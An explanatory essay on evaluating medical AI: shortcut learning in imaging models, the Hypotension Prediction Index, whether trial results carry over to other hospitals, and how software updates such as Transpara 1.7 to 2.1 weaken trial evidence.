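The network seemed to perform better at the hospitals it had trained on when the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the size of the decline in performance there is uncertain.

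This shortcut wouldn't help a model in a trial at a single hospital, because recognizing the hospital can't separate ill patients from healthy ones when they all go there. The same reasoning is mildly reassuring about MASAI. All its images came from one brand of machine, so Transpara can't have found extra cancers there by recognizing the brand.

But shortcuts can also exist within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a model predict the disease.

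### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as the developers of several published COVID-19 models. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering on the X-rays, predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

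The researchers then swapped the small markers that identify the left or right side of the body between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to less than 1% of their former value for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had such a large effect.

Good results at a new hospital don't rule out a shortcut. If COVID-19 is more common in men than in women at both the original hospital and the new one, a network that can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. DeGrave thought it unlikely that clinics had widely adopted the models in the study, according to the University of Washington's Allen School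 (2021).

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected several chest conditions, including collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

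In the test images, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. It was therefore worse at detecting untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than treated ones, which are usually harmless.

A randomized trial in an emergency department would have a good chance of exposing this failure. Patients would arrive without drains, and the network would often miss their collapsed lungs. Alerts about patients with drains would be useless, because doctors would already know about the collapsed lungs they were treating. Tests on stored images from other hospitals might miss the problem, since doctors use drains nearly everywhere. Zech and colleagues likewise warned that a model relying on common medical practice could perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use.

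### Are current models different?

The problem persists in newer models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason so few of the imaging models from the pandemic's first year were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem isn't confined to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and that more training data doesn't necessarily help.

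*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, including some adapted for medicine. Good average accuracy concealed failures on particular findings. An average can hide reliance on a shortcut in the same way, though the paper doesn't show that shortcuts caused these failures.

Some developers now check directly whether a model relies on the wrong features. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), AI coding agents built a "debiased" pneumothorax model from the NIH images. The researchers tested it on 2,201 X-rays from another collection. They also checked whether it relied on the right area, using images on which experts had marked the collapsed lung.

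### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Model A detects the lesion and flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Model B detects only a mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves on its images. The mark happens to appear on the images of 80 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, so both models have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

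At another hospital, where every image carried the mark, B would flag every patient, so its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero. If no image carried the mark, B would flag nobody.

A trial at the first hospital might show no difference between the models, or even favour B. Suppose doctors working alone miss 30 of the ill patients, and their mistakes are unrelated to the mark. B would then flag about 24 of those 30. A might flag only 15, because a lesion too faint for doctors to notice may also be too faint for A. If doctors look again at the flagged images and find the lesions, B will help more patients than A.

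Whether the trial reveals B's reliance on the mark depends on why the mark is more common among ill patients. If doctors send people to that scanner because they already suspect the disease, B's alerts give them no new information, and outcomes are unlikely to improve. But suppose the scanner is in a mobile unit that serves a district where the disease is more common, and the doctors reading the images don't know this. B's alerts then contain useful information, so patients benefit and the trial succeeds. Enrolling more patients at the same hospital would only make the estimate of that benefit more precise.

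A disappointing trial wouldn't identify the shortcut either. Doctors might have ignored good alerts, or the treatment might not have worked.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), sold by Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn anaesthetists 5 to 15 minutes before a patient develops hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that the index combines 23 features of the pressure wave in an artery into a number from 0 to 100, with 85 as the threshold for treatment.

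Small randomized trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) gave mixed but mostly favourable results. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a trial of 99 patients, the median score on a measure combining the depth and duration of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it, but the HPI group had more high blood pressure. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 lung-surgery patients in which the HPI group had less hypotension but no less kidney injury (5 of 75 patients, against 3 of 71). A pilot trial of 214 patients found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the researchers suggested that anaesthetists hadn't acted on the alerts, perhaps because the warnings came too late or the treatment instructions were too complicated.

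Critics doubt that the index adds much to the blood pressure already on the monitor. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the developers' selection of data exaggerated how well current pressure predicts hypotension. If, for example, developers took their examples of stable patients only from periods when the pressure stayed above 75, every reading of 70 in the data would come from a patient heading for hypotension. The model would learn to treat 70 as a near-certain warning, even though pressure often dips to 70 and recovers in real operations.

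*The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial, describes a suspiciously good early result for the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). At one threshold, the index seemed to predict about 55% of hypotension 15 minutes ahead with no false alarms, even though bleeding or a surgeon's movements can lower blood pressure unpredictably. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, suggest that the algorithm may have learned almost exclusively from current blood pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and current pressure was 0.99. According to *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, an HPI of 85 corresponds to a pressure of about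 72 to 76 mmHg.

Low pressure is a genuine warning sign, not a shortcut like a scanner mark. But a trial that compares the index with usual care can't show whether an ordinary pressure alarm set to sound earlier would have worked as well. Ordinary alarms often sound at 65 mmHg, when the pressure is already too low, so the index could help simply by sounding sooner.

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the alarms directly, using recordings from 91 operations in which the anaesthetists couldn't see the index. The team included researchers who had worked on a randomized trial of the index.

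| Alarm | Alarms followed by hypotension | Hypotensive episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| HPI of 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| HPI of 85 or more, immediate | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, immediate | 27.3% | 0.8% |

Most of the index's advantage over an immediate pressure alarm came from the 40-second delay, which filters out brief dips. The team still defends the index, noting that the same HPI value can occur at different pressures and that a high correlation can hide a useful difference in timing. They also point out that nobody has tested the delayed pressure alarm in a trial, which is a fair reason not to assume it would work as well as the index in practice. The timing argument is weaker, because in their own data the delayed pressure alarm gave as much warning as the index.

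The HPI also shows that a tool can change outcomes without giving clinicians new information. Anaesthetists could already see the patient's blood pressure, but an early alarm with treatment instructions may have prompted them to act sooner. A trial therefore won't reveal that a model is uninformative if its alerts prompt useful action anyway.

An extra comparison group can help reveal what a model relies on. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a small German trial that assigned patients to usual care, a treatment protocol alone, or the protocol guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). This design can separate the effect of the index from that of the protocol. To separate the effect of the index from that of simply monitoring current pressure, researchers would need another group with an alarm triggered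 when pressure falls to about 72 mmHg.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* reports the larger trial, which Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues ran at 28 hospitals from October 2022 to February 2024, according to the paper's abstract. The trial found no significant difference in moderate-to-severe kidney injury or in overall complications. The researchers recorded neither blood pressure during surgery nor how closely anaesthetists followed the index. So the index may have predicted poorly, the anaesthetists may not have responded, or preventing hypotension may not protect the kidneys.

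### How to find a shortcut

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular feature, they can split the results by whether that feature is present. In the two-model example, if A performs equally well with and without the scanner mark, the split would distinguish it from the other model.

| Patients | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ill, with the mark | 64 | 80 |
| 90 healthy, with the mark | 9 | 90 |
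| 20 ill, without the mark | 16 | 0 |
| 810 healthy, without the mark | 81 | 0 |

A trial can include this analysis if it records the feature and confirms who was ill, but it is hard to know which features to record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that experts can't label every possible subgroup, and that new treatments can make an existing list of subgroups out of date. Small subgroups also give imprecise results. In their hip fracture study, a network found 98% of all fractures but 90% of the subtle ones, and there were only 38 subtle fractures.

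A reviewer can examine a model's errors without suspecting a particular feature in advance, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains. But the reviewer has to recognize a pattern, and may miss one that affects few patients. Software can help by grouping images that the network processes in similar ways. For collapsed lungs, it produced one group with few errors, in which 84% of patients had drains, and one with many errors, in which 17% did. The same method failed to find useful groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

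Altering an image gives more direct evidence about a model. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers and left the rest of the X-ray alone, so the change in output must have come from the swap. But an edit can create an unnatural image, so the comparison with random patches was important. A large effect on one pair of images also doesn't show how often the marker determines the result.

Interpretability methods can suggest which features to alter. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers and image edges. They also trained a network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones. The network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 can, but it often changed the markers too.

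A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected in them. In the NIH images, most regions contained enough information to identify the hospital, so a model that was recognizing the hospital could still produce a map centred on the lungs.

Developers can also test a collection of images before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one suspected shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The test found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test can rule out only the shortcuts it checks for, and finding a shortcut in a collection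 doesn't prove that a particular model uses it.

### Is a shortcut that helps patients a fault?

If patients do better because of B, the improvement is real whatever B detects, so it may seem pedantic to object that it detects a scanner mark. Doctors use indirect clues too, and may look more closely at an X-ray from intensive care. Some features that count as shortcuts, such as a patient's sex, can also be real risk factors.

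But doctors can misuse a score if they don't know what it is based on. In the example, 80 of the 170 patients with the mark are ill, or 47%. Suppose a doctor knows that patients from the mobile unit have this risk, then sees that B has flagged one. B flags ill patients eight times as often as healthy ones (80% against 10%), so the doctor might multiply the odds by eight and estimate the risk at 88%. The true risk is still 47%, because B's alert gives the doctor no new information.

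The shortcut also determines which patients the model fails. B will never flag the 20 ill patients without the mark, however obvious their lesions are, whereas A will probably miss mostly faint lesions. As with the asthma rule for pneumonia, a better average result could conceal serious harm to one group, especially if doctors are less careful when they see no alert.

A helpful shortcut is therefore no reason to reject the trial's result, but it is a reason to stop describing B as a detector of the disease. If the hospital knew that B was detecting the mark, it could do without the model and give everyone scanned in the mobile unit a second reading. Staff would also know to reconsider that rule when the unit moved to another district.

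## Does a trial result hold in other hospitals, on other scanners and for other patients?

A trial result can fail to hold elsewhere for two reasons. The model may make more mistakes on another hospital's images or records, or it may stay as accurate but no longer improve outcomes because the staff, follow-up care or the practice it replaces are different. A hospital can check accuracy on its own data, but the effect on outcomes is much harder to check. For MASAI, the effect on outcomes is still unknown outside southwest Sweden.

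### Accurate software in clinics that struggled to use it

Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the back of the eye. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. The model had done well on stored images from Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use it at 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, 2020).

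In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because they weren't clear enough to grade. Some clinics had no room that staff could darken, so it was harder to take good photographs of the retina. Patients whose images failed might have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy. The software also needed an internet connection. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, nurses screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

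None of this shows that the model misread the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) later tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. But the study had no randomized comparison group, so it doesn't show whether using the model reduced blindness.

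### Reweighting a trial's result

If the only relevant difference between two places is the mix of patients, there is a simple way to carry a trial's result from one to the other. Researchers estimate the effect within each group of patients in the trial, then average those effects using the new population's mix:

effect in the new population = Σ (share of each group in the new population × effect in that group in the trial)

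Here is an invented example in which AI-supported reading adds fewer cancers in women with dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour.

| | Extra cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of women in the trial | Share at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts not dense | 2.0 | 70% | 40% |
| Dense breasts | 0.4 | 30% | 60% |

The trial's average effect is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.52 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At the new hospital it is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.04, about a third less.

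Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) worked out when calculations of this kind are valid, in *External Validity*. They call the problem transportability. The simple version above needs four assumptions:

- Women in the same group would gain equally in both places, so nothing else that changes the effect differs between them.
- The trial included every group that the new hospital serves.
- Both the AI workflow and the practice it replaces are the same in both places.
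- The hospital knows the mix of its own patients.

The first assumption causes the most trouble. A hospital that reweighted by age and had the same age mix as the trial would predict 1.52 extra cancers, overestimating the gain by nearly half. It could not tell from the formula that it should have reweighted by density instead.

### A difference nobody thought to adjust for

Doctors can list the patient differences that would matter to a radiologist, such as age and breast density. But they can't know whether that list is complete for an opaque model, because the model may respond to something no radiologist would notice.

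*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a commercial program on mammograms from north-east Scotland. At its preset cut-off, the program would have recalled 21,929 of 45,444 women, or 48.3%, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Resetting the cut-off with local data lowered the program's rate to 13.0%. The rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, so the researchers had to set a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software. With these cut-offs, the program would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found, and 47 of the 138 who later had interval cancers.

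Reweighting by age and breast density could not have predicted any of this. A trial run entirely on the older machine software includes no women scanned with the newer software, so it has no results from that group to reweight.

When the same Scottish service later used AI on current patients, the problems were more like those in Thailand. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and that the system's own exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 exams. The evaluation covered only about 63% of the eligible women. The AI helped find 11 cancers among them, in addition to the 106 that routine screening found.

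### Cartwright's argument

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a trial shows only that something worked where researchers tested it. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie argue that before we can expect it to work somewhere new, we also need to know that it can play the same causal role there and that the other things it depends on, which they call support factors, are present.

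One of their examples is a child nutrition programme that seemed to succeed in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, partly by teaching mothers how to feed their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that many of the Bangladeshi mothers didn't control the family's food, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the meals. To spot this problem, someone had to know how the programme was supposed to work and ask whether each step could happen in Bangladesh. Reweighting the results by the children's ages or weights wouldn't have revealed it.

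Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton extend the point to statistical adjustment in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). Reweighting is useful only to people who already know which factors change the effect, and a trial's average result doesn't reveal them.

The argument would require too much if a hospital had to understand every step of the mechanism in its own clinics before using a trial from elsewhere, because by then it might not need the trial. Daniel Steel discusses this circularity in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and proposes comparing only the steps at which the two places are likely to differ.

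That advice would have worked well in Thailand. Anyone who visited the clinics and knew that the software needed clear photographs and an internet connection could have predicted trouble without knowing anything about the model's weights. It would have helped much less in Scotland, where the important difference was how the model responded to the machine's image processing. Cartwright's argument is therefore strongest for the part of the workflow that is hardest to inspect. Still, de Vries and colleagues found the fault and largely corrected it by counting recalls, without having to explain it.

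### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells hospitals record-keeping software and a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

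Epic had reported much better performance, but part of the gap comes from how the two sides defined sepsis, not from using the model in a new hospital. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse and less consistently than Epic had reported.

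Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
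| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The researchers think the model does better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it on a ward, who tend to be sicker and have more complicated conditions. That would explain the lower AUCs in Michigan and Oregon, and people who know the disease could look for this sort of difference in advance.

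The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. The study didn't test whether the alerts improved survival.

Epic's troubles are not evidence against opaque models in particular. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with fixed weights, a type of model people can often understand if the company lets them see it. The second combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, yet it predicted better everywhere. Part of the improvement may have come from the local tuning, and the 2026 study could not show how the model would have done without it. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first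 version.

### What MASAI can tell other countries

MASAI's researchers acknowledge other limits besides its single brand of machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The trial didn't record ethnicity, so nobody can estimate the program's effect within each ethnic group, and a hospital with a different ethnic mix can't reweight the result to match its own patients. The mix could matter, since breast density and the common types of tumour differ between ethnic groups. But the missing data are not evidence that the program works less well for any group.

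Even in a country with similar women and machines, the expected benefit depends on whether MASAI's relative or absolute gain carries over. Detection rose by 29%, or 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women. In the Scottish evaluation, routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, almost twice the rate under double reading in MASAI, partly because British women are screened only every three years. AI would find 2.8 more cancers per 1,000 there if the relative gain carried over, but 1.4 more if the absolute gain did. Which estimate is better depends on why the program helps. If it catches a fixed share of the cancers that radiologists miss, it would find more of them where more women have cancer.

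Some health services have already gone beyond the conditions tested in MASAI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes an Italian guideline that suggests using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The guideline covers 3D mammography as well as the 2D mammography used in the trial.

MASAI's results are harder to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial saved work by removing second readers, which most American clinics don't have. It also had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a single reader. Reweighting the results can't fix this, because it changes the mix of patients, not the groups being compared. Some gain in detection still seems likely, since a lone radiologist misses cancers that a second would catch.

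The effect on false alarms is even less certain. Radiologists recalled about 2% of women in MASAI's AI group, but Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017) found in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* that American radiologists recalled 11.6%. A low AI score might reassure American radiologists and reduce recalls, or extra marks on the image might give them more reasons to recall women.

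Good early results may not hold up in wider use. An earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms did well in experiments, and by 2016 more than 90% of American imaging centres used it. Large studies then showed that it increased recalls and made radiologists less accurate, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). That software was much cruder than Transpara, so AI won't necessarily fail in the same way.

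### EDITH and PRISM

Two very large trials should answer some of these questions. EDITH is running in Britain's national screening programme, and PRISM at six American medical centres. The details below come from EDITH's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025); a copy of PRISM's entry, Veeva's *Impact of artificial intelligence on breast cancer screening*; and UCLA Radiology.

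| | EDITH | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 660,000 women | About 400,000 mammograms |
| Sites | About 30 British screening centres | Six medical centres in five states |
| Comparison | Two human readers | One radiologist without AI |
| AI-supported reading | AI replaces the second reader, or decides whether one or two people read | One radiologist with AI |
| Software | One approved tool per centre, chosen at random | Transpara |
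| Main outcomes | Cancers found, women recalled | Cancers found, women recalled |

EDITH randomizes whole clinic days, so all the women who attend a centre on the same day have their images read in the same way. The group in which AI decides the number of readers is close to MASAI's design, so it is the closest to a replication in another country. The researchers will consider a gain in detection worthwhile if it reaches 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept up to 2 extra recalls per 1,000.

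Choosing each centre's software at random is useful because centres that picked their own might differ in other ways. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes a trial leader as saying that they had tested four systems and would use them. That would put each system at seven or eight centres. Towards the end, the researchers will also run the competing systems on stored mammograms from the trial and compare their accuracy by brand of machine, breast density, ethnicity and other characteristics. Those results could show which differences a hospital needs to adjust for.

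EDITH's designers treat benefit as a separate question from accuracy, which is why the trial is needed despite existing evidence that AI reads mammograms accurately. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI is as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare describes research on 175,000 women in which Google's system found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than human readers.

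PRISM assigns each exam to be read with or without AI just after staff take the images, and the same radiologists read both groups of exams. FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* explains that this lets the trial track how each radiologist's results change with practice. Like MASAI, PRISM has the weakness that working with AI could change how radiologists read without it. Most of PRISM's images will be 3D. If the trial succeeds, it would support giving American radiologists the AI program, but it would not show that Sweden was right to remove second readers.

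Neither trial will do much to answer this question soon. EDITH planned to enrol its first women in May 2026 but started in Cambridge on 23 November, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Recruitment should take about three years, and counting interval cancers will take up to three more. FindATrial lists all six PRISM centres as recruiting.

### Can local testing replace explanation?

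Defenders of opaque models reply to Cartwright that a hospital can find out whether a model works on its own patients without knowing which features the model uses. The hospital can run the model on local images with known diagnoses, adjust the cut-off, and refuse to buy the product if the results are poor. Both the Scottish and the Epic researchers recommend this kind of testing, called local validation.

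The sample a hospital needs depends on what could go wrong. It can detect a badly placed cut-off very quickly, because it only has to count how many exams the program flags. If the hospital expects about 7% and sees 48%, a few hundred exams are more than enough, and it doesn't have to wait for the patients' diagnoses.

Missed cancers take far longer to count. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and preferably 200. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer, a hospital would need about 17,000 exams to include 100 cancers. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a confidence interval from roughly 84% to 96%. To measure sensitivity as precisely in each of four breast-density groups, the hospital would need 400 cancers, or about 67,000 exams if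 the cancers were split equally among the groups.

A hospital can save time by collecting known cancers from past years. But most of those will be cancers that radiologists found, so the hospital also has to include interval cancers or the program will look better than it is. Old images may also come from machines or software that the hospital has since replaced.

Local validation of this kind measures only the model's accuracy. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in detection like MASAI's, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital would need a trial with about 45,000 women in each group. An average centre in EDITH will contribute about 22,000 women in total, divided among three groups. A single hospital therefore has to rely on trials elsewhere for evidence of benefit, and argue that its staff and follow-up care are similar enough to those in the trials. It can argue this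 without understanding the model's weights, since the relevant facts are about people and procedures.

Local testing can therefore establish much of what people expect explanations to establish about a model's accuracy, provided that the hospital has enough patients and repeats the test when something changes. Many hospitals don't have enough patients. Sánchez writes that health systems in Latin America usually import such tools without evaluating them locally, and his review found no eligible study from the region. A screening unit that sees 8,000 women a year would find about 50 cancers, so it would need two years to reach the minimum of 100. It could pool its images with those of other units, but only if the model treats all the units' images alike. The unit would have to test that too, or know what the model responds to.

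## How long does trial evidence last when the model and the data change?

A trial's result becomes weaker evidence as the software and the patients change. MASAI, which tested Transpara 1.7, enrolled its last women in December 2022. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's interval cancer results came out.

### Two versions, the same mammograms

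In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 exams taken at two Norwegian breast centres from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each exam, and the researchers knew which women had cancer found at screening and which had an interval cancer within two years. Because the images were the same, any change in a woman's score came from the software.

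| Exams that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false positives | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All 117,709 exams | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The AUC for both kinds of cancer together rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so the new version, 2.1, is more accurate by the usual measure. But the improvement came from cancers that radiologists had already found without its help. It also gave the top score to more of the radiologists' false alarms, and to no more of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Perhaps its scores agree more closely with the radiologists' judgments. If so, it would be less useful as a check on them than its AUC suggests, though the study didn't test this.

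Many individual scores changed in ways the totals don't show. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to 10 and 11 fell below it, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. One 53-year-old woman with a 4 mm tumour scored 5 with the old version and 10 with the new one. In MASAI's workflow, that change would have meant two radiologists read her exam instead of one.

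The maker says it changed the model's architecture and trained it on more data, from more brands of machine and more breast centres. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious reason in the tumours for the higher scores. They suggest that the new version may be better at recognizing suspicious asymmetries between the breasts, but this is based on a few dozen cancers.

### Can version 2.1 inherit MASAI's result?

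There is a reasonable case that the trial evidence still applies to version 2.1. With that version, more cancers would get a second reader, while the number of second readings would rise by only about 5%. Larsen and colleagues therefore think it might increase detection by more than the 29% seen in the trial.

The benefit from those second readings may be small, however. Of the 58 cancers that rose to a score of 10, 23 had been called normal by only one of the two radiologists. With version 1.7, only one radiologist would have read them. If each was equally likely to be that reader, about 12 would have been missed, or 0.1 per 1,000 women, compared with MASAI's gain of 1.4. The marks and the higher scores could add to the gain, but a study of stored images can't measure how radiologists would respond to them.

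The case is weaker for interval cancers, MASAI's primary outcome. The share given the top score hardly changed, but with only 200 interval cancers, a rough confidence interval for the change extends about 7 percentage points either way. The new version could be somewhat better or worse at flagging them.

The upper end of MASAI's confidence interval was also close to the trial's limit, at an 18% increase in interval cancers against a margin of 20%. If version 2.1 caused 2% more interval cancers than version 1.7, that upper end would rise to about 1.20 (1.18 × 1.02), and the result would no longer clearly meet the trial's standard. No study of stored images could rule out a difference that small.

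So a hospital can reasonably expect version 2.1 to find at least as many cancers at screening as the version in the trial. It has no particular reason to expect more interval cancers, but it can't claim that MASAI showed non-inferiority for the new version. The effect on false alarms is also unclear, as Larsen and colleagues say that the effect on recalls, and therefore the net benefit, remains unknown.

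Small losses can also accumulate over several updates. If each of five updates raises the rate of interval cancers by 4%, the final rate is 22% higher than at the start, which exceeds MASAI's margin. Yet a trial would need more than six million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting any one of those increases. Comparing each new version with the one from the trial, not just with its predecessor, makes such a decline easier to notice.

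### What would equivalence mean for software?

Medicine already has a way to apply one product's trial evidence to another. Instead of repeating the original drug's large trials, the maker of a generic usually runs a bioequivalence study, in which a few dozen volunteers take both products at different times and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. Regulators typically require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original to lie between 80% and 125% on both measures. If the generic delivers 95% as much of the drug as the original, with an interval from 90% to 101%, it passes on that measure.

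This small study can replace a large one because both products contain the same active molecule, and the drug has to pass through the blood to reach the tissue it acts on. If the same amount of the molecule reaches the blood at about the same rate, little else could make the effect differ. This holds even if nobody knows what the molecule does after that.

Software has no measure that works as well as blood concentration. Equally accurate models can rely on different features and fail different patients, like the two in the scanner-mark example. "Equivalent" could therefore mean several things:

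- **Identical outputs:** Both versions give the same score to every image. An update that only changes the screen layout should pass this test, and developers can check it in hours on stored images.
- **The same decisions:** Scores may differ slightly, but almost every exam stays on the same side of the cut-off. Versions 1.7 and 2.1 fail this test, because 116 of the 937 cancers in the Norwegian study crossed it.
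- **The same accuracy:** The versions make about as many mistakes of each kind, though not necessarily on the same patients.
- **The same outcomes:** Patients do equally well when clinicians use either version. Usually only a trial can establish this.

Trial evidence carries over almost completely when the new version's outputs are identical to the old one's, which is the closest match to bioequivalence. Equal accuracy is a much weaker match, though developers may be tempted to treat it as enough. Version 2.1 is more like a new drug for the same disease than a generic, because its maker intended it to behave differently.

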